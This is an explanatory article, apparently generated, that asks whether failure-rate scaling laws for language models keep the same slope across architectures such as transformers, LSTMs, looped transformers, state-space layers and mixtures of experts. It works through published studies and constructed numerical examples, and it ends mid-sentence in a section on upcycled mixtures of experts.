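# Whether failure-rate scaling laws hold across language model architectures

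## What it means for a failure-rate scaling law to hold across architectures

A failure-rate scaling law describes how the failure rate of language models on a task changes with scale. The failure rate is the share of test items on which a model gives a wrong or unwanted output, such as a false answer or code that does not run. Scale means the size of the model, usually measured by its parameter count, the number of values that training adjusts, though some studies use the amount of training text or computation instead. On a plot with two logarithmic axes, failure rates often fall in a nearly straight line as scale rises. Most such lines come from one network architecture, the transformer. It is an open question whether other architectures follow the same line, or at least one with the same slope.

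Whether the law holds across architectures matters to forecasters because large models are expensive to train, so they have to estimate a future system's failure rate by extrapolating from smaller ones. A new architecture may have only one or two smaller models to extrapolate from. If the law is equally steep for every architecture, a forecaster can measure the new one once, at a small size, and take the steepness from the long record of transformers. If the steepness differs, that forecast can be badly wrong, and the error grows with the distance extrapolated.

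### The line and its slope

The law has the form

f(N) = A · N^(−b)

where f is the failure rate, N is the parameter count, and A and b are positive constants that the researcher fits to the data. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log f = log A − b · log N

which is the equation of a straight line. Its slope is −b, the change in log10 f for each tenfold increase in N. The slope is negative when failures become rarer with size. The intercept is the height of the line at some reference size. If N counts parameters in billions, A is simply the failure rate at one billion parameters.

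In a hypothetical scaling law with a slope of −0.28, doubling the parameter count multiplies the failure rate by 2^(−0.28), or 0.82, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 10^(−0.28), or 0.52. A model that fails on 30% of items at 1 billion parameters would then fail on about 16% at 10 billion and 8% at 100 billion. Each tenfold increase removes the same proportion of the remaining failures, so the gain in percentage points shrinks from about 14 to about 7.

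*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, calls the power law a local empirical model and warns that its slope can change between experimental regimes. It also adds a constant to the power law for the error that no amount of scale removes.

### Failure rates near 0 and 1

The constructed law above is a straight line, so it predicts an impossible failure rate of 109% when extended down to 10 million parameters. The failure rates of real small models cluster just below 100% instead, where a logarithmic axis makes their improvement hard to see. When failures fall from 99% to 90%, the model succeeds ten times as often, but log10 f falls by only 0.04, compared with a full unit when failures fall from 10% to 1%.

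The usual remedy is the logit, log(f/(1 − f)), the logarithm of the odds of failing. On this scale both of those improvements have the same size, 1.04 units in base 10. The logit runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, so every prediction converts back into a failure rate between 0 and 1. Where failures are rare, 1 − f is close to 1 and the logit nearly equals the plain logarithm, so the original law changes little.

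Benchmark researchers use the same method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits scores with an S-shaped logistic curve, because a model scores 0% on a test that is too hard for it and 100% on one that is too easy. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) fits a logistic curve to benchmark scores against the logarithm of parameter count, and treats the curve as a model of the odds of success on single questions rather than of the average score.

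The choice of scale does change the slope, however. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) fitted a power law to 650 measurements of error in vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and then refitted it on the logit scale. The bounded logit fit predicted about as well inside the measured range and produced no impossible values at the edges, but its exponents were different. They differ because the slope on the logarithmic axis equals (1 − f) times the slope on the logit axis, where f is the failure rate. At a failure rate of 5% the two slopes nearly agree, but at 80% the logarithmic slope is only a fifth of the logit slope. Two architectures can therefore share a slope on one scale and differ on the other if one fails much more often than the other at the same size.

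Measurements near the limit of a scale can also produce what looks like a real difference between architectures. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), factual recall improves with model size at slopes between 0.218 and 0.238 for the Mistral, Llama and Gemma series, but at 0.366 for Qwen3. The smallest Qwen3 model recalls almost nothing, and the paper attributes part of the steep slope to improvement from that near-zero start. Someone who saw only the slopes might well have attributed the difference to Qwen3's design.

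### Failure rate and training loss

Most of the literature on scaling concerns training loss rather than failure rate. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) started this work for language models. It measured cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the actual next token (a word or piece of a word). Over transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the loss fell as N^(−0.076), so doubling the parameters multiplied it by 0.95. That is a much flatter line than the constructed one above.

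The idea that architecture might not change the slope is even older. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reported power laws in training set size across several fields of machine learning, and found that better architectures improved the intercept "but not the exponent".

Loss and failure rate measure different things even for a single token. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, give the example of a model that assigns the correct token a probability of 0.28. A system that always outputs the most probable token gets this one right if every other token is less probable and wrong if two others are more probable, but the loss is the same in both cases. Across 24 models from four series, the negative logarithm of the share of correct top choices also followed a power law in model size, with an exponent below 0.1 and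 close to the exponents for loss.

Applying the scaling law to whole tasks rather than tokens requires a further assumption. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) supposes that a task has T steps and that the model gets each one right with probability e^(−L), where L is the loss. The model then completes the task with probability e^(−LT), so when failures are rare, the failure rate is roughly L times T. The failure rate therefore has the same slope as the loss. Halving failures requires halving the loss, which takes about 90 times the computation under the Chinchilla scaling law of 2022 (a refinement of the 2020 work). However, the derivation treats every step as equally hard, while real test items vary in difficulty.

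Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy directly to training compute, without first predicting the loss. They trained transformers of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks, correcting multiple-choice scores for lucky guesses. In their law, −log(accuracy) falls as a power of training compute. If f is the failure rate, −log(accuracy) equals −log(1 − f), which is almost equal to f when f is small. The law therefore matches the ordinary failure-rate law where failures are rare, and bends into an S-shape where they are common. Laws for loss also need a constant, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can bring its loss to zero. The accuracy law omits this constant, because a model could in principle score perfectly on a benchmark with a correct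 answer key.

Both constants in that law had to be fitted separately for each benchmark. So even if two architectures had the same slope for loss, their failure rates on a given task might fall at different speeds. Much of the available evidence is about loss, so it bears on the question only indirectly.

### Architectures and model families

A network's architecture is the set of operations it applies to its input and the way they are arranged. In a transformer, attention gives each token direct access to all the tokens before it, but the computation this requires rises steeply with the length of the text. A recurrent network, such as the classic LSTM, reads token by token and carries forward a summary of fixed size. State-space models such as Mamba are newer relatives of recurrent networks, with a simpler update rule that allows much of their training to run in parallel. Hybrids mix attention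 layers with recurrent ones. A mixture of experts contains many parallel sub-networks and a router that activates a few of them for each token. Its total parameter count is therefore larger than the number in use at any moment, and a researcher has to decide which to use as its size.

Transformers and recurrent networks fail at different tasks. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained small networks on synthetic exercises made of short programs. When the networks had to follow a long chain of updates to a variable, the transformer's accuracy dropped quickly as the chain grew, while a recurrent network stayed near perfect. When they had to retrieve one entry from a long list, the recurrent network deteriorated and the transformer did not. A hybrid of the two handled both exercises. The experiment varied the difficulty of the exercises but not the size of the networks, so it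 doesn't measure how failure rates scale with size. It is still a good reason to expect the gap between two architectures to depend on the task.

A model family is a set of models of several sizes from one developer, which usually share an architecture, training data and a training recipe. Families are easy to collect because companies publish them, and researchers often compare families when they would like to compare architectures. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) studied 20 models from five families. A safety probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations to detect, for example, a false statement. The probe's error fell along a straight line on log-log axes in every family, but each doubling of model size multiplied the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 (a slope of about −0.40) and by 0.93 in Ministral-3 (a slope of about −0.10).

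Qwen3.5, the steepest of the five, is on Merrill and colleagues' list of hybrids. It also had its own training data and its own developer's recipe, so we can't tell from a comparison of published families whether the architecture made it steeper. For their own scaling study, Merrill and colleagues kept the data and settings the same and trained a transformer, a recurrent network and a hybrid at seven sizes each. Probe error measures how often the probe ranks a harmless example above a harmful one, or the equivalent for other labels, which is not quite a failure rate.

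How much the architectures differ also matters. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) reports that an estimate agreed "across architectures", but both were GPT-2-style transformers that differed in how they encode token position. The hybrid of Merrill and colleagues replaces three quarters of the attention layers. Agreement between two such similar transformers is little evidence of what happens after a change that large.

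### Three claims under one phrase

"The law holds across architectures" can mean three things: failure rates follow a straight line in every architecture, each with its own slope and intercept; the lines share a slope but have different intercepts; or all architectures lie on a single curve.

For a forecaster, the difference determines how much of the new architecture must already exist. Suppose, in another constructed example, that transformers fail on 30% of items at 1 billion parameters with a slope of −0.28, and that the forecaster wants to predict a new architecture's failure rate at 100 billion.

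| What architectures share | What the forecaster must measure on the new one | Forecast at 100 billion parameters (constructed) |
|---|---|---|
| The straight-line form only | At least two sizes, in practice more | Depends on the slope those models show |
| The form and the slope | One size; say it fails on 20% of items at 1 billion | 5.5% |
| The whole curve | Nothing | 8.3% |

If architectures share only the form of the law, a forecaster can still use it to extrapolate within a new architecture. Wu and Wei fitted their laws to the smaller models of a family and predicted the probe error of larger ones, coming within 0.02 of the measured value in 72% of cases. But a shared form does not justify using a slope from other models. If the forecaster in the example has one model that fails on 20% of items and guesses the slope from the range that Wu and Wei found, the forecast failure rate at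 100 billion parameters ranges from about 3% to more than 12%.

A shared slope removes that uncertainty and also keeps the ratio between the architectures' failure rates constant, which makes them easy to compare. In the example, the new architecture fails two thirds as often as the transformer at every size, so a transformer needs about 4.3 times the parameters to match it. If the slopes differ, the ratio changes as the models grow, and the lines can cross, so the architecture that is better at small scale becomes worse at large scale. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to separate the initial gap between two conditions from the difference in how fast they improve. The paper applies this method to different kinds of test text and finds crossings. Models trained on one corpus, for example, were slightly worse on Singaporean English than on Nigerian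 English at small scale but better on it at large scale.

The claim that all architectures share a single curve is the most convenient but the least plausible. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs with transformers on the same data. The LSTMs matched the transformers on tokens early in a passage but fell behind on later ones, so the two architectures did not share a curve, at least for loss.

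By 2024, forecasters had used all three assumptions. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) described earlier laws for benchmark scores, some of which gave every family the same slope and intercept, while others gave each family its own pair. The first kind ignored real differences between families, and the second needed several models per family, which often did not exist. *Sloth* proposed a law with shared slopes and a separate intercept for each family, so one small model was enough to estimate a new family's intercept. This law often predicted the scores of larger models better than the alternatives did, although for some benchmarks a common intercept worked nearly as well. Parallel lines are therefore a useful working assumption for families, but this result does not test whether the slopes are equal, because a law with few constants can predict better than a more accurate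 one when data are scarce.

Researchers are divided among three views. The first is that all architectures share one slope and differ only in intercept. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) proposes this for training loss, as a hypothesis that still needs verification. The second is that the trend is a straight line across architectures but the slope varies, as Wu and Wei found when they compared families. The third is that failure rates follow no single law, because the trend depends on what is being tested even within one architecture, as it did in the 255 transformers that Held and colleagues trained.

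## The case for one slope shared by all architectures

Researchers who expect a single slope argue that the exponent b depends on what almost all language models share, such as the text they learn from and the way they turn scores into probabilities. In their view, a better architecture lowers only the coefficient A. Nearly all the evidence for this concerns training loss, so the argument also needs to link loss to failure rates.

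### The observation of 2017

The idea began as an observation, without a theory to explain it. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They roughly doubled the portion of the dataset used at each step and recorded the best model's error. Most earlier theory gave exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the measured exponents were between 0.07 and 0.35. Models within a field shared an exponent, which varied between fields.

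The agreement within fields rests on few comparisons. The study covered six models in four fields, so at most two fields can have had more than one architecture. The translation experiment is closest to this question because it measured a failure rate, the share of tokens the model got wrong, but it used only one architecture (LSTMs with attention). Its exponent was 0.128 when the model grew with the data. For two models of fixed size, the exponents were 0.360 and 0.300, using a fit that included a constant for the error they could not eliminate. The method of fitting alone can therefore change an exponent almost threefold, so it may account for different slopes that two papers report for two architectures.

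*Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) later remarked that exponents seem not to depend on network size once the network is large enough. This is a weaker claim, because a large and a small transformer still have the same design.

### The universality hypothesis

Liu and Gore give the view a theoretical basis. They borrow the term "universality class" from physics, where very different materials can follow power laws with identical exponents near a phase transition. They define a class as a set of fixed exponents together with all the models that follow them. Within a class, changes to the architecture or the data alter the coefficients but not the exponents. They place today's large language models in a single class with three exponents and propose a separate mechanism for each exponent.

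The first mechanism concerns the model's width m, the number of values that represent each token inside the network. A model has to represent far more than m features, so the features overlap and interfere. This interference adds a loss proportional to 1/m.

The argument for depth, the number of layers ℓ, is that most layers do similar work. Each makes a small correction to the representation, and their errors partly average out, which leaves a loss proportional to 1/ℓ. In a simplified network, successive layers could also follow a smooth path, in which case the loss falls as 1/ℓ³. Liu and Gore chose 1/ℓ because trained transformers appear to behave that way. An architecture whose layers divide up the work differently could therefore have a different exponent.

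The mechanism for training time comes from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*. A language model ends by giving every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total, so that they become probabilities. The next token is often nearly certain, and to express near-certainty the model has to push the scores far apart. Let s be the standard deviation of the scores. In a one-layer model, once s is large but still well below its target value, the loss and its gradient are approximately

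L ≈ c/s and −dL/ds ≈ c/s²

where c is a constant. Training increases s at a rate proportional to the gradient, so

ds/dτ ∝ 1/s², which gives s ∝ τ^(1/3) and L ∝ τ^(−1/3)

Here τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates (the sizes of the adjustments) over all training steps. Training for eight times as long halves this part of the loss.

The derivation doesn't involve the layers below the output, so a state-space model that ends in a softmax and trains on the same loss function should have the same exponent for training time. That makes this the most persuasive part of the case. But when Liu and colleagues gave the one-layer model flat probability distributions to learn, its loss fell almost exponentially instead of as a power law. They claim the one-third exponent only for the intermediate stage of training, when the scores have spread out but are still far from their targets.

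Adding the three parts together gives

L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀

where L₀ is the loss that no model can remove. The parameter count of a transformer is about 12m²ℓ. If a developer increases width and depth in proportion, the parameter count N grows as the cube of the width, so the width and depth terms both fall as N^(−1/3).

The one-third exponent describes the reducible loss, which is the loss above L₀. The exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 is much smaller, but it describes the total loss, because their law had no such constant. With the coefficients that Liu and Gore fitted to the Chinchilla experiments, a model with 1 billion parameters and unlimited data would have a reducible loss of about 0.37 above a floor (L₀) of 1.76, so the slope of its total loss would be only about −0.06. Exponents from two analyses are comparable only if both treat the floor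 the same way.

Liu and Gore mostly fixed the exponents at their theoretical values and fitted the coefficients. As a check, they also let the exponents vary:

| Models | Measure of scale | Exponent in the hypothesis | Exponent when fitted freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, four sizes | Training time | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla, 235 runs | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla, 235 runs | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
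| Chinchilla, 235 runs | Training data | 0.33 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer, 324 runs | Parameters | 0.33 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer, 324 runs | Training data | 0.33 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

Most of these exponents are close to the theoretical value of one third. Those for Chinchilla's width and Farseer's parameter count differ from it by more than two standard errors, but the practical difference is small. A hundredfold increase in parameters leaves 25% of the reducible loss with an exponent of 0.30 and 22% with an exponent of one third. The fits omit the least-trained runs, including 80 of Farseer's 404, because the law is supposed to hold only for well-trained models.

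The larger problem is that all three sets consist of dense transformers, which use every parameter for every token. Their exponents stay much the same across developers and datasets, but this hardly tests a change of architecture. Liu and Gore expect mixtures of experts and looped transformers to keep the exponents if the mechanisms still operate, and to differ mainly in the coefficient for depth. They offer no fits for either. They write that "more work needs to be done to further verify this hypothesis", and mention preliminary evidence that other classes exist.

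### An exponent from the statistics of language

In another explanation, the exponent comes from the training data, and architecture again has no effect on the slope. The intuition is that a model learns common patterns first and rare ones later, so its rate of improvement depends on how quickly patterns become rare. In Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), a simple model learns items whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, a power law in which a few items are very common and most are rare. If the Zipf exponent is α, the error falls with the amount of data as a power law with exponent α/(1 + α). Hutter called the model "totally unrealistic" as an account of deep learning, though he thought it captured a true reason for scaling laws.

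*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* works from measurements of real text instead. It uses two numbers:

- γ measures how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the reader sees more of the preceding text. The remaining uncertainty, above the level that no amount of context removes, falls as n^(−γ), where n is the number of preceding tokens.
- β measures how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens weakens with distance. The strongest correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β).

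A model can use a distant token only if its training data reveal the correlation. With P training tokens, random noise in the estimated correlations has a size of about P^(−1/2). The correlation at distance n stands out from the noise when n^(−β) is larger than P^(−1/2), so the greatest usable distance is

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its reducible loss is the uncertainty that remains after n* tokens:

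L − L₀ ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The exponent for training data is therefore γ/(2β), which does not depend on any property of the network. For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the values are 0.265 and 0.94, which give 0.141. The researchers then trained transformers and measured the exponents from the first five points of each learning curve. The 95% intervals were 0.177 to 0.195 for TinyStories and 0.132 to 0.155 for WikiText, and both contain the calculated value. This agreement is impressive because the formula has no constants fitted to the learning curves, although the usable distance in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens.

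The learning curves covered only transformers, two in the GPT-2 style and, for TinyStories alone, one in the LLaMA style. The researchers also trained Mamba, a state-space model, but used it only to check that their estimate of the text's uncertainty did not depend on the transformer. They did not report a scaling exponent for it. They conjecture that state-space models and convolutional networks share the exponent, but they describe this as a possibility to explore.

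An architecture could change the slope by violating the derivation's assumption that a model quickly learns to use the tokens within its reach. If the loss from using them badly falls as P^(−δ), the exponent for the total loss is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). Architectures that learn fast enough for δ to be at least γ/(2β) therefore share a slope, and slower ones have a flatter slope. The researchers expect shallow networks to be among the slower ones. They checked that a GPT-2-style transformer was fast enough, and someone could run the same check on a state-space model. γ/(2β) may not be an upper limit on the exponent, since convolutional networks have learned faster than transformers on some artificial hierarchical languages.

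The two theories give different exponents for training data, 0.14 to 0.19 in one and one third in the other. Liu and Gore suggest that both are right at different stages. Early in training, when a model's predictions are still vague, the slope depends on the data. Later, when the predictions are sharp, the softmax determines the slope, which steepens to one third. If so, an architecture that reached the later stage sooner than another would show a steeper slope over the same range, even though both followed the same laws. And if data do set the exponent, as comparisons of losses on different texts also suggest, a difference in slope is evidence about the architectures' design only if they were trained on the same text.

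### A joint law for looped transformers

In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) fitted a law with shared exponents to looped transformers, a design that Liu and Gore expect to belong to their class. A looped transformer passes its input through the same block of layers several times, which saves parameters but not computation. They ran 116 training runs at six compute budgets, with one, two, four or eight passes through the block. A model with one pass is an ordinary transformer. All the models performed 20 layers of computation per token and used the same data and training recipe.

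The joint law is

L = E + A · (N₁ + r^φ · N₂)^(−a) + B · D^(−d)

where E is the loss floor, N₁ is the number of parameters the model uses once per token, N₂ is the number in the repeated block, r is the number of repetitions and D is the number of training tokens. The exponents a and d are the same for all four designs. The exponent φ measures the value of repetition. At φ = 1, running a block four times is as good as having four separate blocks, and at φ = 0 the repetitions add nothing. The fitted value was 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four repetitions therefore matches an ordinary one with 580 million. Under the joint law this ratio is the same at every size, so looping shifts the line but does not tilt it.

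The joint law has 6 fitted parameters, compared with 20 for separate laws for the four designs, but it is somewhat less accurate. Its largest error was 0.036 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), while the reported maximum for the separate laws was below 0.007. The losses of the four designs differ by only about 0.1 nats, so the joint law's largest error is more than a third of the difference it is meant to explain. Its typical error was much smaller, at 0.010 nats, and it explained 99.72% of the variance in loss, only slightly less than the 99.76% to 99.83% of the separate laws. However, those percentages imply a typical error of about 0.008 nats for the separate laws, which is more than their reported maximum. That maximum may therefore be too low, and the fivefold gap between the largest errors may be exaggerated.

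The separate laws fit better, but they have more parameters and so would fit at least as closely even if the slopes were equal. Fitted separately, the parameter exponents were 0.251, 0.216, 0.191 and 0.235 for one, two, four and eight repetitions, with no steady trend. Schwethelm and colleagues warn against comparing these exponents directly, since the experiment determines them only weakly and a repeated parameter is used in more computation than an ordinary one. A more direct test would let only the exponents differ in the joint law.

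Training at a larger scale also supports parallel lines. The researchers trained an ordinary model and a looped model with four repetitions, using about 20 times the largest budget of the main experiment. The looped model's loss was 0.061 nats higher, within the range of 0.05 to 0.08 nats found at the smaller budgets. The shared exponent fits the universality hypothesis less well, since it was 0.199 over all the runs and 0.266 over the four smallest budgets, rather than one third.

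All four architectures are variants of one design, with the same attention, kind of layer and softmax output. They differ in how often they reuse their layers. The study is good evidence that sharing parameters leaves the slope roughly unchanged, but it doesn't test replacing attention with a recurrent or state-space layer, which is a much larger change.

### From loss to failure rate

Suppose that the loss exponent really is the same for every architecture. The reducible loss R of an architecture is then A · N^(−a), where only A depends on the architecture. Suppose also that its failure rate on some task is a power of that loss, f = K · R^κ. Substituting one into the other gives

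f = K · A^κ · N^(−aκ)

The slope of the failure rate is −aκ. Differences in A and K between architectures change only the intercept. But κ, the percentage by which failures fall when the reducible loss falls by 1%, has to be the same for all architectures and constant over the range of sizes the forecaster is interested in.

In a hypothetical example, two architectures both have a loss exponent of 0.30 and fail on 20% of items at 1 billion parameters. If κ is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, their failure slopes are −0.30 and −0.15. At 100 billion parameters, the first fails on 5% of items and the second on 10%, even though their reducible losses have fallen by the same proportion.

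This could easily happen, because training loss is an average over all tokens and a task may depend on only a few of them. One architecture might improve mostly on the tokens that matter for the task, and another mostly on other tokens. In synthetic exercises by Merrill and colleagues, transformers and recurrent networks failed at different things, which makes this more plausible. Measures such as probe error could also have different slopes if the architectures had different values of κ, even if their loss exponents were identical.

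The slopes can differ even when both architectures have the same link between loss and failure, if that link is not a power law. Take the task of T steps from *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, with the reducible loss R in place of the full loss, so that f = 1 − e^(−TR). Let both architectures again have a loss exponent of 0.30, but let one have twice the reducible loss of the other, with TR equal to 2 and 1 at the same size. These constructed architectures have the following slopes at that size:

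| | TR = 2 | TR = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 86% | 63% |
| Slope of log f | −0.09 | −0.17 |
| Slope of the logit of f | −0.69 | −0.47 |
| Slope of log(−log(1 − f)) | −0.30 | −0.30 |

The better architecture improves faster on the logarithmic scale and more slowly on the logit scale. Only −log(1 − f) recovers the shared exponent, because it equals TR under this assumption. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the same quantity to benchmark accuracy. The slopes on all three scales converge where failures are rare.

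Schwethelm and colleagues came closest to testing the link when they refitted their law to 18 downstream tasks, using the loss on the correct answer. They found that φ was 0.46 for general text, 0.58 for factual knowledge and 0.71 for reading comprehension. Results for mathematics and simple reasoning were too noisy to fit. The higher φ for reading comprehension implies that a looped model with the same general loss as an ordinary one should do somewhat better at that task, so general loss alone does not determine task performance. A constant advantage would change only the intercept if the link were a power law, but it would also change the slope if the link curved as in the last example. These results measure losses rather than failure rates, so they do not give κ. Measuring κ would require plotting failure rate against reducible loss separately for each architecture and comparing the slopes.

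## The case that slopes differ between architectures

If all architectures share a slope, the better of two designs keeps the same proportional advantage at every size. Researchers who reject a shared slope argue that some designs make better use of added capacity, so their advantage grows with size. Suppose two architectures both fail on 20% of items at 1 billion parameters, but have slopes of −0.30 and −0.20. At 100 billion parameters, the first fails on 5% of items and the second on 8%. The second needs 32 billion parameters to match the first at 10 billion, and 1 trillion to match it at 100 billion. A forecaster who compared them only at 1 billion parameters and assumed a shared slope would predict equal failure rates at every size.

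The usual explanation for a difference in slope is a bottleneck, which in a recurrent network is the fixed-size summary of earlier text. As the network grows, it stops making most of its easier mistakes, and a larger share of the remaining failures involve information that the summary has lost. Adding parameters elsewhere in the network does little to prevent those failures, so the curve flattens. The LSTMs that Kaplan and colleagues tested in 2020 fit this account, since they fell behind transformers mainly on tokens late in a passage.

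A bottleneck could, however, leave the exponent unchanged and add a floor, a constant failure rate that scale doesn't remove. Suppose the second architecture has the same exponent as the first, 0.30, but also fails on 5% of items at any size. If it fails on 20% of items at 1 billion parameters, it fails on 12.5% at 10 billion, and a line through those two points has a slope of −0.20. The mistake would be visible only at much larger sizes. At 1 trillion parameters, this architecture fails on 6.9% of items, while the line predicts 5%. Supporters of a shared exponent can therefore explain many apparent differences in slope as differences in the floor, but a forecaster who borrowed the first architecture's slope would still be too optimistic.

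### Transformers and older designs

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues made the first broad comparison in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022). They scaled up ten architectures, including mixtures of experts, convolutional networks, transformers with approximate attention and Universal Transformers, which reuse the same layers. The architectures improved at different rates, and the best one changed with scale. The ordinary transformer scaled best, although other architectures sometimes performed better with the same training compute.

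A change in ranking is weaker evidence of different slopes than it seems, because a little noise can swap the order of two lines that run close together. Training recipes also matter. Researchers developed most of them on transformers, and a recipe that suits a small unconventional model may suit a large one less well. Schwethelm and colleagues tested looped transformers, which belong to the same group of designs as the Universal Transformer. The looped models' lines were nearly parallel to those of ordinary transformers trained with the same recipe.

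The comparison between transformers and LSTMs has had more influence on forecasting, through a dispute about how fast algorithms improve. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Their main model assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as multiplying the parameters and data, with the exponents unchanged, so progress shifts the scaling line without changing its slope.

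In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that progress to particular innovations. The earlier estimates implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. When they removed important innovations from small models one at a time, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. According to the literature, innovations they hadn't tested added less than another factor of ten, which left a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

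They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several scales and found different exponents in the compute-optimal law, which relates training compute to the best achievable loss. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with compute, and small experiments understate it. Including this effect let them account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the move from LSTMs to transformers. Many other innovations made little difference to the exponent.

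This is probably the best evidence that a change of architecture can change the slope, and it explains why so many changes do not. But the 6,930-fold figure depends on extrapolating from small experiments to the budgets of 2023, and over that range a small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the gain. Unequal training could also explain the difference in slopes, since an LSTM with a poor training recipe might fall further behind as it grew. Liu and Gore could accept the result and keep their hypothesis, because they allow for other universality classes and an LSTM may belong to one, but their claim would then cover fewer architectures. The experiments measured loss, so they don't show how much the gap in failure rates grows.

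### Replacing attention in a trained transformer

LSTMs are an old design, and newer recurrent layers may scale better. *What Matters in Linearizing Language Models?* (Haller, Golde and Akbik, 2025) compares seven such layers by linearization, which replaces a trained transformer's attention layers with more efficient recurrent ones and trains the converted model (the student) to imitate the original (the teacher). All the students had SmolLM2 teachers and used the same data and training recipe, so the comparison comes closer to isolating architecture than a comparison of published model families does.

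The seven layers all keep a memory of fixed size and differ in how they update it. Linear attention only adds new information, so old entries accumulate. RetNet fades the whole memory at a fixed rate, while GLA and xLSTM fade it at a rate that depends on the input. DeltaNet overwrites entries related to the new token. Gated DeltaNet and Kimi's layer combine overwriting with fading.

Haller and colleagues trained each design at about 140 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters and averaged its scores on seven tasks. Subtracting those averages from 100% gives approximate failure rates, and the slopes below connect the smallest and largest models:

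| Layer | Failures at 140M | Failures at 360M | Failures at 1.7B | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (teacher) | 55% | 47% | 37% | −0.16 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 60% | 54% | 41% | −0.16 |
| DeltaNet | 62% | 59% | 44% | −0.13 |
| xLSTM | 59% | 52% | 42% | −0.13 |
| RetNet | 62% | 56% | 45% | −0.12 |
| GLA | 61% | 54% | 46% | −0.12 |
| Kimi | 60% | 56% | 48% | −0.08 |
| Linear attention | 67% | 63% | 55% | −0.08 |

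The steepest slopes are twice as steep as the flattest. xLSTM was the best student at the two smaller sizes, but Gated DeltaNet overtook it at 1.7 billion parameters. Haller and colleagues report that the gap between linear attention and the gated models widened from about 14% to about 20% of the teacher's score. They conclude that linear attention's weakness is intrinsic and that more parameters cannot overcome it.

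How much the gap changes with model size depends heavily on the architecture being compared. From the smallest models to the largest, it grew from 15 to 23 points against Gated DeltaNet, but only from 19 to 21 against xLSTM and from 14 to 16 against GLA. Against Kimi, it shrank from 17 points to 11. Kimi's result also casts doubt on the proposed explanation that overwriting gives a layer a better scaling exponent, because Kimi's layer overwrites too but improved almost as slowly as linear attention.

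Noise is a serious objection because there are only three model sizes. DeltaNet's slope is −0.06 between the two smaller models and −0.18 between the two larger ones, so its points are far from a straight line. Guessing also distorts the slopes. WinoGrande, one of the seven tasks, offers two answers, and linear attention scored about 51% on it at both smaller sizes. A model that close to chance can improve considerably before its score changes. But the choice of axis does not explain the difference between linear attention and Gated DeltaNet, whose slopes are still −0.20 and −0.32 on the logit axis.

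Every student in this experiment trained on 3 billion tokens, which is about 21 per parameter for the smallest models and fewer than 2 for the largest. A layer that learned slowly from its teacher would therefore have fallen behind at the largest size even if its eventual slope were the same. Haller and colleagues partly addressed this objection by training the largest students on 10 billion tokens. The gaps persisted, and the best designs had largely stopped improving after 6 or 7 billion. However, nobody can calculate the slopes of fully trained students without equally long runs at the smaller sizes.

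The table also contains a result that favours a shared slope. Gated DeltaNet has no attention layers, but its failure rate was between 9% and 15% higher than its teacher's at every size, with no trend. Replacing attention raised the failure rate but barely changed the slope. Some of the similarity in slope may come from weights the student inherits from its teacher, so a model trained from scratch might behave differently. Still, a good recurrent layer seems able to improve with size about as fast as attention on these tasks, at least up to 1.7 billion parameters, while a poor one improves more slowly.

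Results on tasks with long inputs look different. Haller and colleagues hid a short piece of information in a longer text and asked the largest student models to retrieve it. On the easiest version, with 2,000 tokens of text, Gated DeltaNet succeeded 82% of the time, xLSTM 25%, and linear attention 0%. A bottleneck should cause this kind of failure. The experiment found a large gap, but it used only one model size, so it can't show whether the gap grows with scale.

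### Mixtures of experts

Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, studied mixtures of experts made by upcycling. This method starts from a trained dense model, copies its feed-forward blocks to make several identical experts, and continues training so that the experts can specialise. The loss followed the law

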